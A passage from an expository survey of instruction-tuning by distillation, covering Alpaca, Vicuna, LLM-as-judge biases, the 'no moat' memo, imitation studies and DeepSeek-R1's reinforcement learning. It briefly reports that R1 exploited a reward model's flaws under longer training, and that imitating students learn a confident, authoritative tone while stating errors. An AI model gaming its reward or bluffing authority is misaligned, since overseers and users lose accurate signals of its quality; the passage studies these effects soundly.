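or 3.7 percentage points. Alpaca's win rate was 50.3%, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 58%. A model that was clearly a little worse, with a true win rate of 45%, would still win 90 or more of 179 comparisons about one time in 11.

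The test set has 252 prompts, but the announcement gives results for only 179 and does not explain what happened to the other 73. If those were ties, the models were more alike than the reported results suggest. If the students left them out, the result may depend on which ones they chose to omit.

The judges were Alpaca's makers, who had been reading its output for weeks and could have recognized its style even with the model names hidden. Judges in the Self-Instruct study had also given text-davinci-003 the top grade on 76% of these prompts. When both models answer a prompt well, the judge has to choose by length, tone or taste, so the choice is little evidence of which model is more capable.

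*AlpacaFarm (2023)* reports a larger evaluation, in which crowd workers judged responses to 805 prompts, including the original 252. Alpaca won 40.7% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the teacher's lead was unlikely to be chance. Untuned LLaMA won only 6.5%, so Alpaca had closed most of the gap between LLaMA and its teacher.

Both comparisons, like the Self-Instruct evaluation, used only single requests. The training data did too, so it included no examples of multi-turn conversation or work on long documents. None of these evaluations would have revealed any resulting weakness in those tasks.

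### Errors in the model and its data

Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca produced toxic language and stereotypes, and that it stated falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003 did. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. The answer was fluent and Dar es Salaam is Tanzania's largest city, so a judge who did not look it up could easily have accepted it.

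Some of the errors were in the training data. Stanford's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, the document that accompanies the data, says that some instructions may have no good answer. To find the weaker examples, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score all 52,002 examples for accuracy from 0 to 5, and only 9,229 scored 4.5 or more. They concluded that most of the data was of low quality, which seems harsh because about 39,000 examples scored at least 4.

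Still, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the 9,229 filtered examples to the original Alpaca on all four test sets. Three people also compared 13-billion-parameter versions of the two models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. Training on a random sample of the same size gave a worse model, so the gain came from the choice of examples. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower after training on the filtered data (38.8) than after training on all of it (40.9).

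Alpaca could therefore have been a better model with less than a fifth of its training data. But the improved version relied on two RLHF models from OpenAI, text-davinci-003 to write the answers and ChatGPT to select which ones to keep.

### The demo and OpenAI's terms of use

The team released a public demo along with the data and code. The demo ran every answer through an OpenAI content filter and added a statistical watermark so that others could recognize Alpaca's text. The team closed the demo on 21 March, after eight days. Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to 'Hallucinations' and Rising Costs* attributed the closure partly to false statements. The team's own notice mentions hosting costs and inadequate filters.

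By then the recipe was public, and that mattered more. More than 2,400 people had copied the code by early April, according to The Stanford Daily, and one offshoot, Alpaca-LoRA, could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. LLaMA's license did not let Stanford distribute Meta's parameters, so Stanford later released the model as the differences between Alpaca's parameters and LLaMA's. Anyone who had LLaMA could add these differences to its parameters to get Alpaca.

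The team restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's license was non-commercial, Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures, and OpenAI did not allow customers to build competing models. On the day of the release, Willison quoted a clause against using OpenAI's services to develop "foundation models or other large scale models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), in a version dated the next day, forbid customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", whatever the size of the model. The broader wording was probably not a response to Alpaca, since OpenAI would have had only a day to redraft its terms.

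Under the same terms, customers owned the answers they received and could sell or publish them if they followed the rules. The terms do not define "compete", and it is unclear how far the clause could apply to someone who downloaded the 52,000 examples without ever having been OpenAI's customer. Taori and colleagues built Alpaca but took the terms as a reason to forbid its commercial use. OpenAI's *Business terms* still forbid using output to develop competing models, with exceptions, and now also forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks".

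### Does Alpaca show that preference data was unnecessary?

A user of the forum LessWrong linked to the announcement and pointed out that Alpaca had matched an RLHF model with supervised fine-tuning alone. The user took this as apparent confirmation that RLHF improves performance but "is not essential".

The near-tie cannot support that conclusion. If imitation works well, LLaMA will end up close to text-davinci-003 whether PPO greatly improved that model's answers or added nothing. The comparison measures how well LLaMA copied its teacher, so a researcher who wants to learn what preference data contributed has to change the teacher.

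Taori and colleagues did not run that test, but they listed alternatives to text-davinci-003 among their questions for future work. The evidence suggests that a teacher trained without PPO would have produced a weaker but still usable Alpaca. In the human evaluation by Wang and colleagues, text-davinci-002's answers were acceptable almost as often as text-davinci-003's, so a model trained on the older model's answers would have had only slightly fewer good ones to imitate. This is a guess about one narrow kind of task, and it concerns only reinforcement learning. Because text-davinci-002 also depended on human ratings, the comparison does not show how Alpaca would have turned out if OpenAI had never collected any.

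Alpaca shows that a developer can cheaply skip the second and third steps of InstructGPT once somebody else has carried them out. Text that cost less than $500 gave another company's base model much of the benefit of those steps.

### Yudkowsky on selling access to a model

The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the LessWrong post. In a Twitter thread the day after the release, he argued that selling access to a model means "giving away your business crown jewels". On this view, the training that turns a base model into an assistant is valuable, and Alpaca matters because it shows how cheaply others can copy the results.

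He argues that pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, is very expensive but mostly uses text that anybody can collect. Meta had also just released a base model. The later training needs little computing power, and its cost is in the private data, which companies had counted on to keep competitors behind. But a competitor with a comparable base model doesn't need that data, because it can train on the assistant's answers.

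Yudkowsky doubted that the law would help much. No court had tested a ban on training with a model's output, and he expected people to share copies over BitTorrent, with no need to make a profit, even if a company won such a case. He concluded that AI companies would make money only if they had some advantage other than their models' abilities, hid the inputs and outputs from customers, or could successfully sue imitators. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* took up the argument and suggested that similar projects might already be under way, using larger, leaked LLaMA models and answers from GPT-4.

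Several people replied that distillation was not new. Yudkowsky answered that the new point was that copying the assistant training costs far less than copying a whole base model through its answers. He also said he would not have shared a thought with the opposite implication for AI business models, which is a reason to treat the thread as one side of the argument.

Alpaca supports part of Yudkowsky's claim, since the team got the benefit of expensive private data for a few hundred dollars. But his statement that competitors can "nearly-clone" a model is too strong for an assistant that lost about 59% of comparisons with its teacher in the larger test and made more factual errors. Yudkowsky's claim assumed a comparable base model, and LLaMA 7B was small, which may explain the shortfall. Hashimoto told The Stanford Daily that he did not expect the research to change the competition between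 companies, because a company with a better base model keeps its lead as long as the base model is the bottleneck.

Others thought somebody was sure to build a model like Alpaca, and that Alpaca was simply the first. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford and formerly head of research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the newspaper that the race to instruction-tune LLaMA began as soon as Meta released it. Taori and colleagues listed other open projects in progress, including OpenChatKit and Open Assistant. A builder might not even need to pay OpenAI for answers. Yudkowsky had noted in passing that a large enough collection of a model's questions and answers would work just as well, whoever assembled it.

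## Vicuna: LLaMA trained on users' ChatGPT conversations

Sixteen days after Yudkowsky's thread, LMSYS, a group of students and faculty at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego, released a model built from such a collection of other people's questions and answers. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. In the announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS put the model at more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though that figure means much less than it seems to.

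### What ShareGPT supplied for free

The conversations came from ShareGPT.com, a site for publishing chats with ChatGPT. Users posted them with an open-source Chrome extension (*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, 2023). LMSYS downloaded them through the site's public interface, removed some inappropriate or low-quality ones, and split long conversations into pieces short enough for training.

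Stanford had paid OpenAI for Alpaca's tasks and answers. ShareGPT's users had already collected ChatGPT's answers, along with the prompts and follow-up questions they had written for their own purposes. Because they wrote these to ChatGPT, Vicuna depended on an RLHF model for its prompts as well as its answers. The conversations were also much longer than Alpaca's examples. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later copy of the ShareGPT data with 94,145 conversations, which average 3.5 exchanges each and 348 tokens per answer. Every Alpaca example is a single exchange with an answer of about 65 tokens.

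Although LMSYS did not need to query ChatGPT to get this data, it released Vicuna for non-commercial use only, citing LLaMA's license, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. It had no plan to release the conversations.

### Did users share the better answers?

People who post a conversation chose it from among several, perhaps because they liked the answers. If so, the ShareGPT data was weakly filtered by human preference, a little like the data for FeedME, which kept only the samples that labelers gave the top rating. This is an inference, and the nearest measurements come from other datasets.

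Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and four other services. They think users probably share the conversations they find appropriate or valuable. An OpenAI moderation tool flagged 2.9% of the user messages in their collection, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of chatbot conversations, and 6.05% in WildChat, a log of conversations with people who accepted recording in return for free access. The gap with WildChat could reflect users' choices about what to share, but since the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M was also low, it may have more to do with who used WildChat.

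The evidence on answer quality leans the other way. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, had a language model classify users' replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 30.3% of cases in the shared conversations and 25.2% in WildChat. If users strongly preferred to share good answers, the shared conversations should have had the lower rate, although the two collections also differ in models and conversation length. Some people may share a chat because they caught the assistant in a mistake.

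Any such filter was coarse, because it applied to whole conversations and left no rejected answer to compare with the accepted one. It also added little to the preference data already used to train ChatGPT. It might have mattered more in a world without RLHF, because users of a purely supervised assistant could still have shared their favorite conversations, giving builders some human selection they didn't have to collect themselves.

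### Training on the assistant's side of a conversation

LMSYS adapted Alpaca's training code to conversations with several answers. Take a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens z₁, z₂ and so on. Let mₜ be 1 if token t belongs to one of ChatGPT's answers and 0 if it belongs to the user. Training then minimizes

−Σ mₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

which is the formula for text distillation with a mask, m, that removes the user's words from the sum. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, learns that it is Canberra, and then asks how many people live there. With made-up token counts, the mask looks like this:

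| | Opening question | First answer | Follow-up question | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token positions | 1–8 | 9–14 | 15–21 | 22–31 |
| Mask mₜ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds to the loss? | no | yes | no | yes |

Only 16 of the 31 tokens add to the loss, so the student isn't trained to write users' questions. The questions are still part of its input, and to predict the population figure in the second answer, it has to infer from the earlier exchange that "there" means Canberra.

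LMSYS also raised the maximum length of a training sequence from 512 tokens to 2,048. Based on averages reported by Yan and colleagues, a ShareGPT conversation has about 1,550 tokens, so the old limit would have cut it into at least four pieces. Longer sequences need far more memory because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and four times the length means about 16 times as many pairs. To save memory, LMSYS recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them and used FlashAttention, which processes the pairs in blocks.

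Training the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna took a day on eight A100 chips and cost about $300, while a 7-billion-parameter version cost $140. The larger model would have cost around $1,000 at ordinary prices, but LMSYS rented spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time. Vicuna cost half as much as Alpaca despite being nearly twice the size, and The Decoder's *Vicuna* points out that this was because its data was free. LMSYS used 192 chip-hours, about 0.14% of the 135,000 that Meta had used to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

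### What "90% of ChatGPT quality" measured

To compare Vicuna with other chatbots, LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, such as roleplay, coding and estimation problems. For each question, LMSYS put Vicuna's answer and a rival's into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of 10. LMSYS then added up each chatbot's scores.

| Rival | Rival's total (out of 800) | Vicuna's total in the same comparison |
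|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The 90% figure comes from Vicuna's score of 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS attached an asterisk to the number and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that took part in the project, reports 90% of ChatGPT's subjective quality without that caution.

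The ratio of two models' scores measures their relative capability only if a score of zero means no capability and each point stands for an equal amount of it. GPT-4's marks have neither property. If LMSYS had asked for marks from −4 to 5 instead of 1 to 10, and GPT-4 had lowered every mark by five, each total would have fallen by 400. The answers and the gap between the models would be the same, but Vicuna would have had 238 points to ChatGPT's 293, or 81%. Vicuna also fell 162 points short of a perfect score, about 50% more than ChatGPT's 107.

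The same calculation gives untuned LLaMA 74% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Evidently even poor answers earned many points. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which model it was compared with, more than the 55 points that separated it from ChatGPT.

LMSYS also reported a more useful figure, that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. Two equally good models would each reach at least 50% on this measure, since ties count for both. With only 80 questions, the standard error is between 5 and 6 points, so these ratings are consistent with Vicuna being as good as ChatGPT or well behind it.

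GPT-4's verdicts also depended on the order of the answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with ChatGPT on the same 80 questions, with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 51.3% of the wins when Vicuna's answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, although the instructions told it to ignore the order. The two orders led to conflicting verdicts on 37 questions. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in either position. GPT-4 could recognize a clearly better answer, but Vicuna and ChatGPT were close enough that the order decided many of the questions.

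### How far GPT-4 agreed with people

LMSYS soon studied its own method more carefully. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude as judges and looked for four weaknesses.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured position bias by generating two similar answers to each question with the same model and having each judge compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude 24%. When its verdicts conflicted, GPT-4 usually favored whichever answer came first.

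In a test for verbosity bias, 23 answers that contained a numbered list were padded with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each wrongly preferred the padded answer in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

They also suspected that models acting as judges favor their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than people did, but the judges also favored some other models, and the researchers could not determine whether the judges were biased toward themselves.

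The last weakness was in grading mathematics. In one example, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 got the right total, $280, when it solved the problem itself. But when judging one chatbot's answer of $115 against another's of $295, it added the same three numbers to $295 and declared the second chatbot correct. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. The failures fell to three when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference.

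Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. They recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers of six models. GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Those percentages exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Many of the comparisons were also easy, such as GPT-4 against untuned LLaMA. For pairs of models with similar win rates, agreement was closer to 70% even with ties excluded.

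Wang, Li and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about GPT-4 as a judge from the harder comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT, with ties included. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 52.7% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with that majority 71.7% of the time, but their own votes counted towards it, which inflates their figure. Having GPT-4 explain its judgment before scoring, and averaging its scores over both answer orders, raised its agreement to 62.5%. The two studies are compatible, since GPT-4 could judge reasonably well whether Vicuna beat Alpaca but not how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT.

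### Vicuna in MT-Bench and in blind votes

Zheng and colleagues replaced the original questions with MT-Bench, 80 harder questions written by people, each with a follow-up. A model might have to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 still graded the answers, but it graded each one separately, so their order couldn't affect the scores.

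They also opened Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor puts a question to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch announcement, the group contrasts these votes with its earlier evaluation, in which GPT-4 had supplied both the questions and the verdicts. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two models have ratings A and B, the first should win a share of

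1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

of their contests. The table takes its scores and ratings from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which covers 42,000 votes up to 19 June. The last column applies the formula to them. GPT-3.5-turbo was the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sold to programmers.

| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Elo rating | Implied wins against GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
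| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 1130 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 1061 | 40% |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 930 | 24% |
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 2.61 | 826 | 15% |

So people preferred ChatGPT's model to Vicuna by about three to two. This was a remarkable result for a model that cost $300 to fine-tune, and a large improvement on Alpaca. A month earlier, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) had shown a slightly wider gap, equivalent to Vicuna winning 37% of the time. LMSYS both built Vicuna and ran the Arena, but voters did not know which models they were judging.

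Vicuna's overall rating doesn't show that it trailed GPT-3.5 by much more in mathematics than in the humanities or science. Zheng and colleagues calculated each model's average win rate against the other models in each category. Vicuna came close to GPT-3.5 in the humanities (47.5% to 53.8%) and science (47.0% to 52.8%), but not in mathematics (18.0% to 63.8%). Its MT-Bench score also fell more on follow-up questions, from 6.81 on the opening questions to 5.96, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 8.08 to 7.81.

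Training on full conversations, rather than only their opening exchanges, did not raise Vicuna's score on MT-Bench. By the time of the paper, LMSYS had 125,000 cleaned conversations and had trained several 7-billion-parameter models on different parts of them. The model trained on full conversations scored 6.00, and the one trained only on the opening exchange of each scored 6.04. A third model, trained on 3,000 varied conversations with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 5.95. Perhaps LLaMA already had most of what it needed to follow a conversation. Or perhaps GPT-4's scores as the judge depended heavily on an answer's tone and layout, which a few thousand examples can teach.

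Public votes have a related weakness. LMSYS noticed that casual users penalized refusals more than subtle errors. Google's PaLM 2 lost about a fifth of its contests because it refused to answer. Users also asked few very difficult questions, and often could not tell which answer to a difficult question was right. This probably helped Vicuna, whose faults were mostly in reasoning and accuracy.

### LLM judges since 2023

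The order of the answers would matter less if LMSYS repeated its first evaluation today. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from current LLM judges. Judges have also become more accurate on hard cases. A judge based on GPT-4o scored only 57% on the answer pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), where guessing would score about 50%. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4.

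Researchers disagree about whether LLM judges still favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* finds that length has a negligible effect on all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* finds this bias in all five of its 2026 LLM judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds the bias in most models but not in Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred shorter answers. The studies measure the bias in different ways, and *Reliability without Validity* warns against extending its result to other tasks.

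A newer concern, that judges may favor models trained on their own answers, applies more directly to Vicuna. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student models on answers from different teachers and then used the same teachers as judges. With GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 as teachers and a 7-billion-parameter student, each judge gave its own student a win rate about 24% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average for that student. The effect disappeared when they paired GPT-4o with Meta's LLaMA 3.3, and it was strongest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn recurring features such as format, which the related judge rewards.

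Vicuna was a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and its own answers were judged by GPT-4, another OpenAI model. If GPT-4 favored the style of OpenAI models, that probably inflated Vicuna's results against Bard and untuned LLaMA more than its result against ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's answers had the same style.

### "We have no moat"

On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that models like Vicuna had wiped out the leading companies' advantage. Patel and Ahmad (2023), introducing the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, note that they disagree with it and that it gives one employee's opinion, not Google's. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the memo had circulated inside Google since early April. Simon Willison, in *Leaked Google document* (2023),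 called it the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while.

A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Sernau argued that Google had "no secret sauce" and neither did OpenAI. He said that since LLaMA leaked in early March, outsiders had been doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He thought customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and he advised Google to publish its own small models and work with the open developers.

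Sernau based much of his argument on how fast and cheap fine-tuning had become. He was especially impressed by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the base model's parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a 5,000-by-5,000 table of parameters, which has 25 million entries, LoRA can express the correction as the product of a 5,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-5,000 table, which together have 80,000. One person with a good laptop could make such a correction in an evening, and others could add theirs on top. He expected these improvements to accumulate faster than a large company could retrain a giant model.

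The memo was right about the cost of fine-tuning but overstated how good the results were. Sernau considered Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect", yet wrote that the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". For Koala, a similar model from Berkeley, he cited a test in which people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. That measure counts every tie in Koala's favor. Koala's rating in LMSYS's blind votes implied it would win about 31% of contests with GPT-3.5-turbo.

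Sernau also gave little weight to where the open models' abilities came from. He noted that Vicuna's builders had got around OpenAI's restrictions by collecting "impressive" dialogues from ShareGPT, and that many good datasets consisted of the best responses from an existing model. A developer who trains on another model's responses needs a newer model to copy each time the leaders improve. Sernau named Meta, the maker of LLaMA, as the one clear winner. If OpenAI had no moat, that was partly because its users were publishing responses from a model trained with human feedback, and anyone could copy them.

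## What students learned from ChatGPT, and what they did not

Later that May, the Koala team tested the memo's argument in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which cites the memo as a sign that many people expected closed models to lose their advantage. They trained students of several sizes on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output, asked people to rate the students' answers, and tested the students on questions with known answers. People rated the best student's answers close to ChatGPT's, but on factual questions the LLaMA students did worse than the base models they started from.

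### Broad and targeted imitation

The researchers started from three base models: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

Most of the data was meant to cover everything ChatGPT does. It combined about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published comparison with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges from chatbots on two Discord servers. All of it was already public, so the researchers did not have to query ChatGPT.

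They also built a small dataset for a single task, answering factual questions like those in Natural Questions, a benchmark whose answers come from Wikipedia. They took ten of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs, such as "name of the bird in the lion king" ("Zazu"), showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for more in the same style. This gave them 6,000 examples.

71 crowd workers compared a student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The workers judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

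Ties again count in the student's favor. If raters called 40% of the pairs ties, a student as good as ChatGPT would score 70%, so the result is compatible with the two being nearly equal. But the researchers had removed prompts about programming, because crowd workers could not review code reliably. In a sample of 50 ChatGPT queries from ShareGPT, 16% were about programming.

The scores on Natural Questions look very different:

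| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, and the larger model scored 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT. Broad imitation lowered its score to 15, while training on the targeted examples raised it to 27.

Part of the decline is due to the format of the students' answers. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, so a student that has learned to reply in friendly paragraphs may be marked wrong even when its reply contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the decline to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Worked examples in the prompt would have shown the students how short an answer to give, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompts included any.

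Much of the improvement probably also came from learning the form of the answers. Six thousand trivia questions can cover only a small fraction of the facts in the test, so the targeted data can't have taught LLaMA most of the answers it got right. It more likely taught LLaMA to give short answers from what it had learned in pretraining. If so, the score of 27 roughly measures what the base model had already learned.

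Form explains the other results less well. The broad students also failed to improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and HumanEval, a programming test. More imitation data didn't help on any of the benchmarks and didn't raise the human ratings much. Benchmark scores and human ratings both rose steadily with the size of the base model.

### Lists, length and tone

To find out why raters liked answers that were no more accurate, the researchers measured how closely each student's answers resembled ChatGPT's in style. For comparison, they had ChatGPT answer the same prompts again, since its own answers to a prompt also vary. The student columns show how much data each student was trained on.

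| | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

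After training on 150 million tokens, the student matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT matched its own. It learned to sound authoritative from far less data.

One of the paper's examples, a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, shows how this can mislead a rater. Both models open with an overview, list differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's list is mostly right. The student claims that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic, and the rest of its list is no more accurate. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would have to judge the answers mostly by their layout and confident tone.

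GPT-4, used as a judge, misjudged the models in much the same way. Its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

### Refusals transferred too

Students trained on more ChatGPT data also produced less toxic text when tested on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations. The researchers attribute this to the students learning to decline as ChatGPT does.

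OpenAI had worked hard to make ChatGPT behave this way. The students learned some of that behavior from ordinary shared conversations, without safety guidelines or preference data of their own. But students can learn ChatGPT's refusals only if their training data contains them, which probably explains why training on Code-Alpaca's programming examples had made LLaMA more toxic.

### What distillation could replace

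Gudibande and colleagues explain their results much as OpenAI had explained InstructGPT's, by arguing that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. They credit this view to John Schulman, who led much of OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning. Their largest dataset was tiny compared with LLaMA's pretraining data, so fine-tuning on it could change how the model answered much more easily than it could change the model's knowledge.

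The same view implies that imitating a better model can do harm. One of the seed questions asks who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-O*, and the answer is Masi Oka. If LLaMA never learned this in pretraining, training on the answer teaches it the fact but also rewards it for naming a plausible actor when it doesn't know. It may then guess on other questions too. The Natural Questions results can't show how large this effect is, because the test scores a wrong guess the same as an admission of ignorance.

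The conclusion means that a company with a much stronger base model is fairly safe from imitators, because they can't acquire the model's abilities from a modest number of its answers. But a company that fine-tunes a widely available base model on private data is exposed, because anyone with a similar base model can cheaply copy the resulting behavior. The point about base models is a reply to the memo, and the one about private data is close to Yudkowsky's argument about Alpaca.

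The traits that the students copied from ChatGPT (staying on task, a helpful manner, declining some requests) are largely the ones that OpenAI had paid contractors to encourage through RLHF. Imitation could therefore replace the contractors' costly data, but not a stronger base model. As with Alpaca, only a teacher trained without RLHF could show whether the traits had needed RLHF in the first place.

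The researchers list several reasons why their conclusions might not hold:

- ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions in pretraining, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate the gap. (This wouldn't explain why the students fell below their own base models.)
- They used only supervised fine-tuning. A builder could also have ChatGPT judge the student's answers and train on its verdicts.
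- They gathered their data in simple ways, and a more careful choice of examples might have taught the students more.

They also used a base model's size as a stand-in for its quality, though better pretraining data can improve a model without making it larger. The point about careful data turned out to matter most.

### A teacher trained on checkable answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1 and then used its reasoning to train six smaller students.

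DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations. A program checked the answers, in place of human raters or a reward model that predicted their ratings. For a mathematics problem, it compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it ran the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it had no reliable way to check them.

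The algorithm, GRPO, is a simplified relative of the PPO used for InstructGPT. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and compares each answer's reward r with the others:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (This ignores a separate reward that DeepSeek gave for the correct format.) If all 16 answers are wrong, none scores above the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training can therefore help a base model only if it can already solve some of the problems by luck.

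DeepSeek's base model was good enough to improve through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. This produced R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

However, it was a poor assistant. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, and it won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in several stages. The first stage used a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, some of which human annotators had rewritten in a more conversational style. The next stages were reinforcement learning on checkable answers, supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

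DeepSeek trained R1 on preferences only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. It kept this part short because longer training against a reward model led R1 to exploit the reward model's flaws. The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier assistant, rather than directly from people. V3 compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 of these comparisons.

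This short stage still seems to have made a large difference to how R1 came across in conversation. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, the *Nature* version) gives results for each stage. In the final round, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while the AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The earlier round of reinforcement learning, which used no preferences, had raised the AlpacaEval result by less than 6 points. The preference rewards therefore probably account for most of the later gain, although an LLM supplied both the training preferences and the AlpacaEval judgments, and the two may favor some of the same qualities.

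R1's training did use preference data, and DeepSeek-V3, which supplied the preferences, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. But the training that made R1 good at reasoning depended on checkable answers.

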